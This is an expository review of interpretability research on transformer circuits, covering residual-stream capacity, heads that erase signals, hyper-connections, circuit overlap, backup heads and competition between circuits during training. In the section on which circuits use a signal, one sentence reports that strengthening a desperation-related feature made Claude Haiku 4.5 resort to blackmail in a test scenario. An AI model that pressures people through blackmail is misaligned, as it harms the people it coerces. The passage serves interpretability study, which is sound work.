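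Growth of the residual stream is too slow to produce a sharp horizon by itself. At 4.5% per layer, an output's share of the stream takes about 16 layers to halve, and an output from 25 layers back still has a third of its original share. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily make a signal unreadable. Suppose nothing else has been written along the direction of Turner's early output. A component at layer 30 with reading weights 4.3 times as large then recovers that output at full strength and without interference. Drowning out an old signal therefore frees room only where new signals overlap it.

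A signal's share of the stream isn't a good measure of its influence either. An early output that has shrunk to 1% of the stream may already have changed what twenty other layers wrote. John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream's terms are not independent, even though the stream is their sum. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, every layer between there and layer 30 reads the altered stream and writes something different, so the stream at layer 30 changes by more than the added vector. Because of the neurons and the normalisation, no simple rule describes these changes. Hewitt notes that one can also describe a network *without* residual connections as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on all the others, so the additive form alone does not show that the terms are independent.

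### Narrow channels between heads

Attention heads in GPT-2 small seem to communicate along a few directions at a time. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied the circuit for sentences that mention two people, such as John and Jane, and repeat one of the names. A head in layer 3 detects the repeated name. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about which name to avoid, and a mover head in layer 9 copies the other name.

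To find the signals in the weights, Merullo and colleagues started from an existing measure, the composition score. It multiplies the matrix *W*₁ that an earlier head writes through by the matrix *W*₂ that a later head reads through, and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices:

score = ‖*W*₁*W*₂‖ / (‖*W*₁‖ · ‖*W*₂‖)

For whole heads, the score didn't reliably pick out pairs that were known to communicate. Singular value decomposition splits each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. When the parts were scored separately, a single part of each inhibition head stood out. In one inhibition head, that part's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the top-scoring part of one inhibition head generally weakened the signal by 7–14%, even though the other inhibition heads were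 still working. The head that detects repeated names used two parts.

These signals need only one or two of the stream's 768 dimensions. Moving an inhibition head's output one way along its line makes the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way makes the mover head avoid the second, whatever the names are. But Merullo and colleagues didn't find such a narrow channel in the third kind of connection they examined, between induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous token.

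A narrow channel saves room, but it can carry only so much information. Merullo and colleagues gave the model lists of 3 to 20 objects, repeated all but one of them in a different order, and asked for the missing one. They set the heads' output to many points in the space spanned by the three most important inhibition directions. Different regions of this space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. As the list grew, each region shrank, and at around nine or ten objects the regions began to break up. The model's accuracy also fell as the lists got longer.

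This is unusually direct evidence that a shortage of shared room affects behaviour, but it concerns one channel and does not show that the other 765 dimensions were full. Lack of room also can't fully explain the errors. When the researchers moved the signal to the region for the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects and reached about 51% for eight, which is about the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The space already had room for those answers, but the model didn't move the signal to the right place.

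### Heads that erase

Cancelling also happens in trained models, despite the difficulty that layer normalisation creates. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in a transformer with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions. They tracked how much of a component's output *b* was still present in the stream *a* at later layers, using the projection ratio:

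(*a*·*b*) / ‖*b*‖²

The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present in the stream and 0 if the stream contains nothing along the output's direction. For one head in layer 0, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the attention heads in layer 2 wrote to the stream, then dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 91% of the layer 0 head's output.

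The researchers also checked that these six heads were responding to the early head. They subtracted the early head's output from the information that the six heads copy, but left that output in the residual stream. The projection ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasing had stopped.

The amount removed varied from token to token. It ranged from 70% to 113% in the middle half of cases, so the heads sometimes overshot. One would expect such errors from components that can't read the stream's absolute scale.

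Erasing can also mislead researchers about what a signal is for. The first part of Bloom's test for output signals checks whether a signal aligns with the unembedding of particular tokens. By that measure, the early head seemed to help the model choose " bottom" over " top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". But its apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input, and the heads in layer 2 tended to write an opposite contribution. The second part of the test should catch such cases, because the erasing heads can remove a vector added early but not one added late.

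The early head's contribution may also be unusually easy to cancel because it hardly depended on the head's input, much like the first position in GPT-2 XL. The paper covers one head in one small model, and it shows that a signal disappears but not that any later component uses the vacated directions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes MLP layers that also remove what earlier components wrote.

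In a much larger model, the evidence for erasing is broader but less direct. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing content, a positive value that it is strengthening what is there, and a value near zero that it is writing something new. The similarity was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and largely negative through the rest of the first half. Around the middle of the network the sign changed abruptly, and the later layers mostly strengthened existing content. Csordás and colleagues caution that superposition complicates this reading, and that the measure shows only the erasing when a layer erases one signal while writing another. Most of their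 main results come from only ten maths problems.

### What the later layers do with the stream

Removing layers reveals the same change. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those outputs a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's prediction about as much. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the computations at later tokens barely changed, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens also begins to converge on the final prediction at about the midpoint.

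These results suggest that the first half of the network writes most of the intermediate signals, while the second half mainly writes output signals for the current token. They only partly support Bloom's expectation that later layers would make the best use of earlier work, because the later layers build on the first half but make little use of one another's work.

Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from what each later layer reads, without letting the change spread further, to see which layers read that output directly. Strongly connected layers were not always close together, which counts against a strict layer horizon in this model.

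More depth doesn't seem to change the division much. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found that the proportion of layers doing effective work stayed about the same in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Neither they nor Csordás and colleagues found that models use more of their layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the activity of a small Qwen model to that of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

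One proposed cause is the stream's growing norm, because a layer changes the stream little when its output is comparatively small. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to limit this growth by dividing what each layer reads by the square root of the layer's depth. The method improved pre-training in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, which the paper attributes to deeper layers contributing more. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found, in controlled experiments, that deeper models make worse use of their layers.

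Other results make it doubtful that this growth is why models underuse their later layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the same scaling method brought no improvement on three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. Models that gained layers during training did use more of their depth. Srivastava and Kanan trained models whose gains follow a simple learned function of depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, this made the variance of the stream 4 to 100 times as large as in the ordinary version. Yet these models had a lower loss than both ordinary models and ones with the scaling fix, and they needed an estimated 3.4 times less compute to match the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model. In a series of very deep, narrow models, the loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers. The learned gains made each layer read more weakly and write more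 strongly, so a large norm is compatible with good use of depth.

If the layers in the second half of the network work mostly independently, everything they need must already be in the stream at the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues therefore suggest that the stream's width might be an important bottleneck. They didn't measure how full the stream is, and their cosine results could also mean that the first half has already removed much of what the second half won't need, in which case width would be less of a constraint.

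### Widening the stream

An obvious test is to give a model a wider stream and see whether it improves. Ordinarily, this also makes every attention and MLP layer larger, so any gain could come from the extra weights. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, avoid most of this by keeping several parallel streams, usually four, each of the normal width. Before each component, a set of read gates combines the four streams into one vector. The component works on that vector as usual, a set of write gates distributes its output over the four streams, and a small matrix mixes the streams with one another:

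new streams = mixing × old streams + write gates × component(read gates × old streams)

The gates and the mixing matrix are learned and can depend on the input. *xHC* (2026) develops the design further and motivates it with an argument close to Bloom's, that a single stream limits how much information can pass between layers.

In *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the original design becomes unstable in large models. The mixing matrices multiply across layers, and in a model with 27 billion parameters they could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. Xie and colleagues required the matrices to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to 1, which kept the amplification below about 1.6 times. The resulting model had a loss 0.021 lower than an ordinary model's. It scored 63.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared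 with 59.0 for the ordinary model, and 53.8 on the school maths problems of GSM8K, compared with 46.7. DeepSeek has since used the design in a flagship model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The comparison holds arithmetic operations nearly constant, but moving the wider stream in and out of memory takes time. Xie and colleagues report 6.7% more training time. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, measured 7% to 27% more, depending on the model's width, with less than 1% more arithmetic.

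These gains are what one would expect if circuits had been short of room, but they don't show that this was the reason. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different parts of the design switched off. Every version below except the first has four streams:

| Read and write gates | Mixing between streams | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single stream | None | 1.678 |
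| Fixed | Constrained | 1.678 |
| Learned | Constrained | 1.659 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 |

With fixed gates and constrained mixing, four streams are no better than one. The fixed read gates take the average of the four streams, the fixed write gates add the component's output equally to all of them, and constrained mixing leaves the average unchanged. The average therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary stream, and no component can use the remaining width. This version shows only that extra numbers are useless if no component can access them separately, not that extra room is useless in general.

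The successful versions add both room and control. Zhang and colleagues show that when the streams aren't mixed, a later component reads each earlier output multiplied by a single number, the inner product of the earlier write gates and the later read gates. Suppose component A writes only to the first of two streams and component B writes only to the second. A later component that reads only the first stream receives A's output and nothing from B, even if both outputs lie along the same direction. In an ordinary stream, it would have to read both. Separating the outputs reduces interference, which may well be a real benefit of more room. But the gates also let a model turn early outputs up and late ones down, or undo the dilution that comes with a growing norm. These adjustments could lower the loss even if the stream had plenty of free dimensions.

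Other designs don't separate the two explanations either. Srivastava and Kanan describe attention residuals, a 2026 method that replaces the plain running sum with a learned combination of earlier layers' outputs and keeps the norm from growing. This gives each layer more control over what it reads, but it also keeps separate some information that the plain sum would merge. The Residual Matrix Transformer, which Xie and colleagues mention among earlier attempts to widen the stream, replaces the vector with a matrix that gives features a larger memory. A better test of scarcity would fix the gating rule, vary the number of streams, and measure interference between known circuits as well as the loss. If room was the problem, adding streams should reduce both interference and loss, with the largest gains on inputs that need many signals at once.

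### Splitting the stream

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, tried splitting the residual stream in two to make models easier to interpret. Attention heads write to one vector and MLP layers write to another. Most components read the sum of the two, but attention heads copy content between tokens only from the attention vector. An MLP layer's output can therefore affect which tokens later heads attend to, but those heads can't copy the output itself. In small models of up to about 29 million parameters, trained on school materials, the split raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67.

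The model has lost a set of connections, since no head can carry an MLP layer's output to another token. Less shared room doesn't explain why it does worse, because each of the two vectors has the full width of the original stream, giving the model twice as many numbers to store signals in.

In a separate set of runs, Kerce and Fox also isolated the heads, giving each its own section of the stream and its own part of every MLP layer. This raised the loss by 7.9% compared with unrestricted mixing. The cause is again ambiguous, because the isolated model had fewer weights as well as fewer connections. Cutting a square weight matrix into six separate blocks leaves only a sixth of its weights. A milder version, which let heads exchange information through a single number for each pair, raised the loss by only 2.5%.

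## How circuits share components, supply one another and back one another up

One of the most closely studied circuits is the one GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, uses to complete sentences that repeat one of two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* and traced it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. These heads form a chain, and only the last ones affect the prediction directly.

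### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output using path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence about unrelated names, but let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the logits or one later head. They measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. It averages 3.56 in the intact model, which gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

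| Heads | What they do | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word | Intermediate |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | At the second "John", write where the first one was | Intermediate |
| Inhibition heads | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" | Intermediate |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Output |
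| Negative name movers | Attend to names and lower their logits | Output, opposing |
| Backup name movers | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are missing | Output, after ablation |

The intermediate signals mostly carry a position rather than a name. Wang and colleagues changed the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they made the same change in the inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions had an effect less than 8% as large. The logit lens is poorly suited to finding such signals because a position like "the third word" is not an entry in the vocabulary.

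A component can write an output signal in one context and an intermediate signal in another. For example, the induction heads elsewhere continue repeated patterns by raising the logit of the next token, but in this circuit the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to an earlier name.

The task depends on more than the 26 heads. They keep 87% of the logit difference when all the other heads are ablated, but Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place throughout. The model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is ablated. The list of heads is also incomplete. A search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model most differently found gaps of up to 3.09 between their logit differences.

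### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually test whether two tasks use the same machinery by counting the parts their circuits share. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses three measures. Intersection over union divides the number of shared parts by the total number of distinct parts in the two circuits. Recall divides the number of shared parts by the number of parts in one of the circuits. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of the model's performance on one task that remains when only the other task's circuit is working normally.

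Intersection over union and recall can differ greatly. If a circuit of 10 heads lies inside one of 40, the intersection over union is 10/40, or 0.25, but the recall of the smaller circuit is 1. Both measures also depend on circuit size. Two circuits that each contain a random fraction *f* of a model's parts have an expected intersection over union of about *f*/(2 − *f*), which is 0.01 for circuits that contain 2% of the parts and 0.33 for circuits that contain half.

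### Reuse in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect-object circuit with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. After one solved example, the prompt describes three objects and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so the comparison uses GPT-2 medium. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and finish with largely the same mover heads. The coloured-objects circuit has no inhibition heads or negative mover. Instead, three other heads pass on which object the question is about.

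GPT-2 medium's answer was always one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

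The researchers had to know the right answer to make this repair, so 93.7% is not what the model could have achieved unaided. More informatively, when the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended to those colours less, just as they do with names. The link between the two groups of heads therefore works for quite different inputs, as one would expect of a modular circuit.

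The circuits for other tasks overlapped less. Of the 18 components in the circuit for choosing a year later than a given one, four were also in the coloured-objects circuit and three were in the indirect-object circuit. Of the 16 in the circuit for naming capitals, four were in both of those circuits, and all four were mover heads. These are recall figures, so the gap from 78% is larger than it looks.

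The overlap also shrank with model size. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each of the two original tasks, the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL still played their usual roles in the coloured-objects task, four as movers and one as a negative mover, though they were not among the most important heads for that task. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paths through the network, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads.

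Changing the wording of a task affects its circuit much less. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the indirect-object sentences. Both names then occur twice, so a rule that drops the repeated name gives no answer. GPT-2 small still gave "Mary" a higher probability than the other name in about 89% of cases. Its circuit for these sentences had the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus ten new connections, for a connection overlap of 92%. With a third "Mary", the circuit had 20 new connections and the overlap was 85%.

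Nainani and colleagues also found that ablation can make a circuit look better than it is. On the new sentences, the original circuit alone had a logit difference of 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the whole model. The ablation had cut the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads, so only "John" could register as a repeated name.

### Overlap in newer models

Hanna and colleagues examined ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. Half the tasks were about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The others were about its use, such as recalling capitals or identifying the indirect object. For each task, the circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved 85% of the model's performance. The circuits contained, on average, between 0.7% and 3% of all connections.

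The median intersection over union between tasks was 0.11, roughly ten times the value expected by chance. The indirect-object task, the coloured-objects task and a task about which box contains which object had an average overlap of 0.27. The similarity that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium therefore also appears in newer models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

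Much of the circuits' overlap was in the MLP layers. Every circuit included every MLP layer, and most of the connections common to all the tasks ran from one MLP layer to another. Leaving out these common connections cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap only fell to 0.10. Circuits can also use different parts of the same layer. When Hanna and colleagues split each component's output into its separate dimensions, the circuits generally had little overlap.

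Cross-task faithfulness was low too. A circuit typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another task when both tasks were formal, 14% when both were functional, and 5% or less when there was one of each. This suggests that tasks of the same kind share something useful that counting common connections misses. The results don't test Bloom's prediction that damage to one circuit spills over into others, because cross-task faithfulness measures whether a circuit is enough for another task, not whether that task needs it.

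Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, asked whether the most important heads are more or less likely to be shared. They tested Gemma-9B on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, correct and incorrect sums, and short word problems. For each task they searched for a small set of redundant heads. Removing the whole set had to damage the model's ability to tell correct from incorrect examples, and putting back any ten of its heads had to recover at least a quarter of the loss.

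Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times and compared the heads it selected most often. With a loose cut-off, the overlap between the heads for grammar and arithmetic was about 20%. With a stricter one, it was about 9%, slightly below the 10% for arithmetic and word problems. The very strongest heads hardly overlapped. The researchers conclude that each task has its own key heads and shares weaker ones with other tasks.

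Chance could explain part of this pattern, since a stricter cut-off leaves smaller sets. The difference between 9% and 10% is also too small to mean much, especially as the selected heads varied from run to run. All three tasks use a yes-or-no format, so some of the sharing may be in how the model prepares its answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises the same problem about its own comparison, in which heads selected on a symbolic task also had effects on an ordinary-language version. It advises against assuming that heads will or won't be reused in a new setting.

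### What overlap leaves out

The numbers also depend on how researchers find the circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, and varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common words also gave different circuits, so a difference in connections doesn't by itself show specialisation.

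The search keeps only connections that matter more than a set cut-off, and moving the cut-off one step up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three. The search method also made a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed connections one at a time, and their circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy in the larger models. When they instead ranked all the connections by estimated importance and kept the same number, the circuits recovered only 2–15%. Hanna and colleagues used the ranking method, although they added connections until each circuit reached 85%. Low overlap may therefore come partly from the search, so it is weak evidence that two tasks have separate capacity, even if each task has a single right circuit.

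High overlap is also ambiguous. Two circuits can share a head in GPT-2 without interfering with each other in normal use, because the head writes through 64 dimensions and the circuits can use different directions among them. Ablating the whole head would still damage both. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same name mover head carries entirely different signals for different sentence templates. Even circuits with no heads in common can interfere if they write along the same direction of the residual stream.

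Circuits that use separate directions can still compete for an attention head, because a head has only one set of attention weights at each position. If two circuits need it to attend to different words from the same position, it has to divide its attention between those words.

### Which circuits use a signal

Counting shared parts doesn't show what each part supplies to the others. In a May 2026 note from Anthropic, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner tested whether a feature's connections to later features help predict its effect on a model's answers. They started with two cross-layer transcoder features that were active on a prompt about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green, and both mainly raised the logits of tokens for "green" through the unembedding. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other didn't change the answer.

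Their strongest connections to later features, ranked by TWERA, were quite different. The feature that mattered for grass fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

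The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features using different information about them. On the scale below, 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
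|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it raises | 0.446 |
| The same text, plus its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The later connections helped much more than the tokens did, but the predictions were still poor, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario when strengthened.

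These cases complicate Bloom's test for output signals. Both green features align with the unembedding, so they would pass the part of the test that compares a signal with the vocabulary. But their effects seem to depend largely on which circuits take them as input, and on which of those circuits the prompt activates. Most features may be part output signal and part intermediate signal, in proportions that vary with the prompt. The experiments don't measure those proportions, because inhibiting a feature removes both its direct effect on the logits and its effects through later features.

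### Backup after ablation

Before Bloom predicted that a signal might have several suppliers, Wang and colleagues had found signs of it. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the right name, and the researchers called the eight heads with the largest effect "backup name movers".

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which should favour networks that can cope with missing parts. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output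 adds to the predicted token's logit through the unembedding. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt.

If no later layer reacted to an ablation, its direct and total effects would be about equal. If later layers depended on the missing output, the total effect should be larger. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, so later layers were making up for part of the loss. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. On average, the compensation was only partial. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* also reports it.

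### Spare suppliers or simpler causes

Layer normalisation alone can produce some apparent backup. Suppose the final stream has length 100 and includes one component's output of length 30, at right angles to the rest. Removing that output leaves a stream of length √(100² − 30²), or about 95. Normalisation restores the usual length, which makes everything else about 5% stronger. If the component had added 1 to the correct token's logit and the rest had added 4, the rest now adds about 4.2. The logit falls by about 0.8 instead of 1, though no other component has changed its output.

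This can't explain the main results. The final normalisation strengthens every layer by the same factor, whereas in the example from McGrath and colleagues one attention layer changed much more than the others. A boost of a few per cent is also far too small to replace the three heads that normally do most to raise the right name's score. Normalisation inside the network could still have less uniform effects by changing what later layers read.

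Weaker opposition is a more serious alternative explanation. If one head adds 3 to a token's logit and a later component responds by subtracting 1, ablating the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 2, which looks like backup. McGrath and colleagues saw this in late MLP layers, which pushed the predicted token down less when an attention layer that favoured it was ablated.

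Copy suppression could have the same effect. A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already about to predict. When the head that promoted the token is removed, this suppression weakens. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers have conjectured a link between copy suppression and self-repair.

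Weaker opposition explains only part of the compensation, since layer 20 in the 7-billion-parameter model and the backup heads in GPT-2 small also wrote more. But calling the backup heads spares may be misleading. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mainly copied the repeated name and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different jobs can look redundant on a narrow set of sentences. If so, the backup heads have their own uses and can partly stand in for the name movers on this task.

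There is better evidence for several suppliers working at the same time. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are one example, because removing the main signal of any one of them only weakens the combined signal. Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, in which several parallel pathways in Llama 2 7B wrote the same answer during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the text. Neither case requires a component that becomes active only when another fails.

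Most of the evidence on backups concerns output signals. McGrath and colleagues point out that layer 20 might restore only the missing contribution to the logits, or it might also replace features that later layers need. Telling these apart would require ablating several components at once. Until then, the support for Bloom's prediction about intermediate signals comes from parallel suppliers, not from self-repair.

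### Opposition in normal operation

Some opposition makes predictions better. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative name movers in GPT-2 small help the model hedge. Suppose a model chooses between two names and is right 90% of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 99%, its average loss is 0.47 nats. Lowering the probability to 90% reduces the loss to 0.33. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found a more specific negative mover, which attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. This makes it the most important single head for getting the right answer.

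In newer models, components often oppose one another even when researchers ablate nothing. Patrawala and colleagues compared the outputs of adjacent layers over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, these outputs pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not usually oppose each other. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and absent from GPT-2 and Phi, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

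Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was reacting to the first by changing how much of the first layer's output reached it. The second layer opposed that output more when they doubled it and less when they reduced it. When they removed the output completely, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. This looks like backup in a current model, Llama 3.1 8B, but complete removal never happens in normal use, and they caution that a separate mechanism may be responsible.

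The correction is selective. Of the 50 directions that made up the largest part of a layer's output, the next layer tended to cancel some almost completely and strengthen the others by about half. One possible explanation, which the researchers suggest but have not tested, is that one layer outputs several candidate features and the next uses more of the context to remove the wrong ones. In "1,808,202", for example, a layer might output "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as possible meanings of "202", and the next would keep only the one that fits.

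Such quick cancelling is hard to explain even in a model with limited capacity, because a signal that the next layer removes has been available to only one layer. The cancelling may be a side effect of layers writing before they have all the relevant context. Patrawala and colleagues propose changing the architecture to reduce the corrections. If the loss fell, that would suggest that the corrections come from a constraint of the architecture rather than from an efficient way to compute.

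Whole mechanisms can also compete to determine the answer. If a text states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is, copying from the text favours "Rome", while recalling the fact favours "Paris". Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues, which found that mechanisms for recalling facts compete with mechanisms for following contrary statements, and that the balance between them depends on the context. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a simplified version of this choice, in which one cue meant copying the answer from the prompt and another meant ignoring the prompt and using a memorised pairing. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

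## How circuits compete during training

During training, one circuit can keep another from forming or make it shrink. Components of a finished model can also oppose each other, but they do so within a single forward pass, and none of them disappears as a result. Once a circuit predicts a token well, little gradient remains to strengthen another circuit that predicts the same token. This favours the circuit that forms first, but a later one can still replace it by doing the same job with smaller weights, because weight decay penalises both circuits for the size of their weights.

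### Two circuits for one task

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, worked this out for two circuits that give the same answers on the training data. One memorises the training examples and is confidently wrong on new inputs. The other follows a general rule and is right on both. In their example each circuit is a fixed table of answers, and training adjusts only two numbers, the weight *m* on the memorising circuit and the weight *g* on the general one. There are 113 possible answers. On a training input, the right one has a logit of *m* + *g* and the others have 0, so the right answer has a probability of

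*p* = e^(*m* + *g*) / (e^(*m* + *g*) + 112)

The push on either weight is 1 − *p*. While *g* is still 0, the push on the general circuit depends on the memorising circuit like this:

| Weight *m* | Probability of the right answer | Push on the general circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.430 |
| 7 | 0.907 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

Weight decay adds a charge for each circuit. For a circuit with weight *w*, it is

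(α/2) · (*w*^(1/κ) · *P*)²

where α is the strength of the weight decay and *P* is the size of the circuit's parameters when *w* is 1. A circuit with a smaller *P* is more efficient. The exponent κ describes how quickly the output grows with the parameters. In a simple network with κ layers of weights, doubling every parameter multiplies the output by 2^κ.

The memorising circuit stops growing when the push no longer exceeds the penalty for adding a little more weight, so a small push always remains. If κ is below 2, the general circuit's first small amount of weight carries almost no penalty, so even this small push makes it grow. As it grows, the push falls below the penalty on the memorising circuit, which then starts to shrink.

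Varma and colleagues prove that when κ is below 2, both circuits survive, with weights proportional to *P*^(−2κ/(2 − κ)). When κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, with *P* = 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorising one, so the general circuit should end up with eight times the weight of the other. As with features sharing a dimension, the curvature determines whether the circuits share the weight or one gets all of it. The formula also implies that when κ is above 2, the first bit of weight adds the most to the weight-decay penalty, so an efficient circuit that forms late might never get started.

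In the simulation, the general circuit began with a push 200 times weaker than the memorising circuit's. It grew noticeably only after about 2,500 steps, then took over from the memorising circuit, and the total size of the parameters fell. When the researchers made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. When they let both circuits learn equally fast, the network generalised from the start.

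### Which circles survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, watched many rivals at once in networks trained to add numbers modulo *n*, usually 59. Each number has an embedding vector, here of 128 dimensions, and two hidden layers of 100 neurons read the vectors of the two numbers to be added. Trained networks place the numbers around circles in the embedding. A circle of frequency *k* puts the number *t* at

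(cos(2π*kt*/*n*), sin(2π*kt*/*n*))

For *n* = 59 there are 29 different circles. A random embedding contains a faint, distorted version of every one, and a Fourier transform gives each circle's strength, or signal. The signals are all similar at the start, but by the end of training typically three to five circles remain and the signals of the others have fallen to almost zero.

A circle is more likely to survive training if its initial signal is strong. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the rest of the network and the data split. A circle's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived. They then changed the signal of a single circle before training. The circle almost always survived when they raised its signal far above the others, and rarely survived when they lowered it far below them. This is good evidence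 that a strong initial signal helps cause survival, rather than just being correlated with it.

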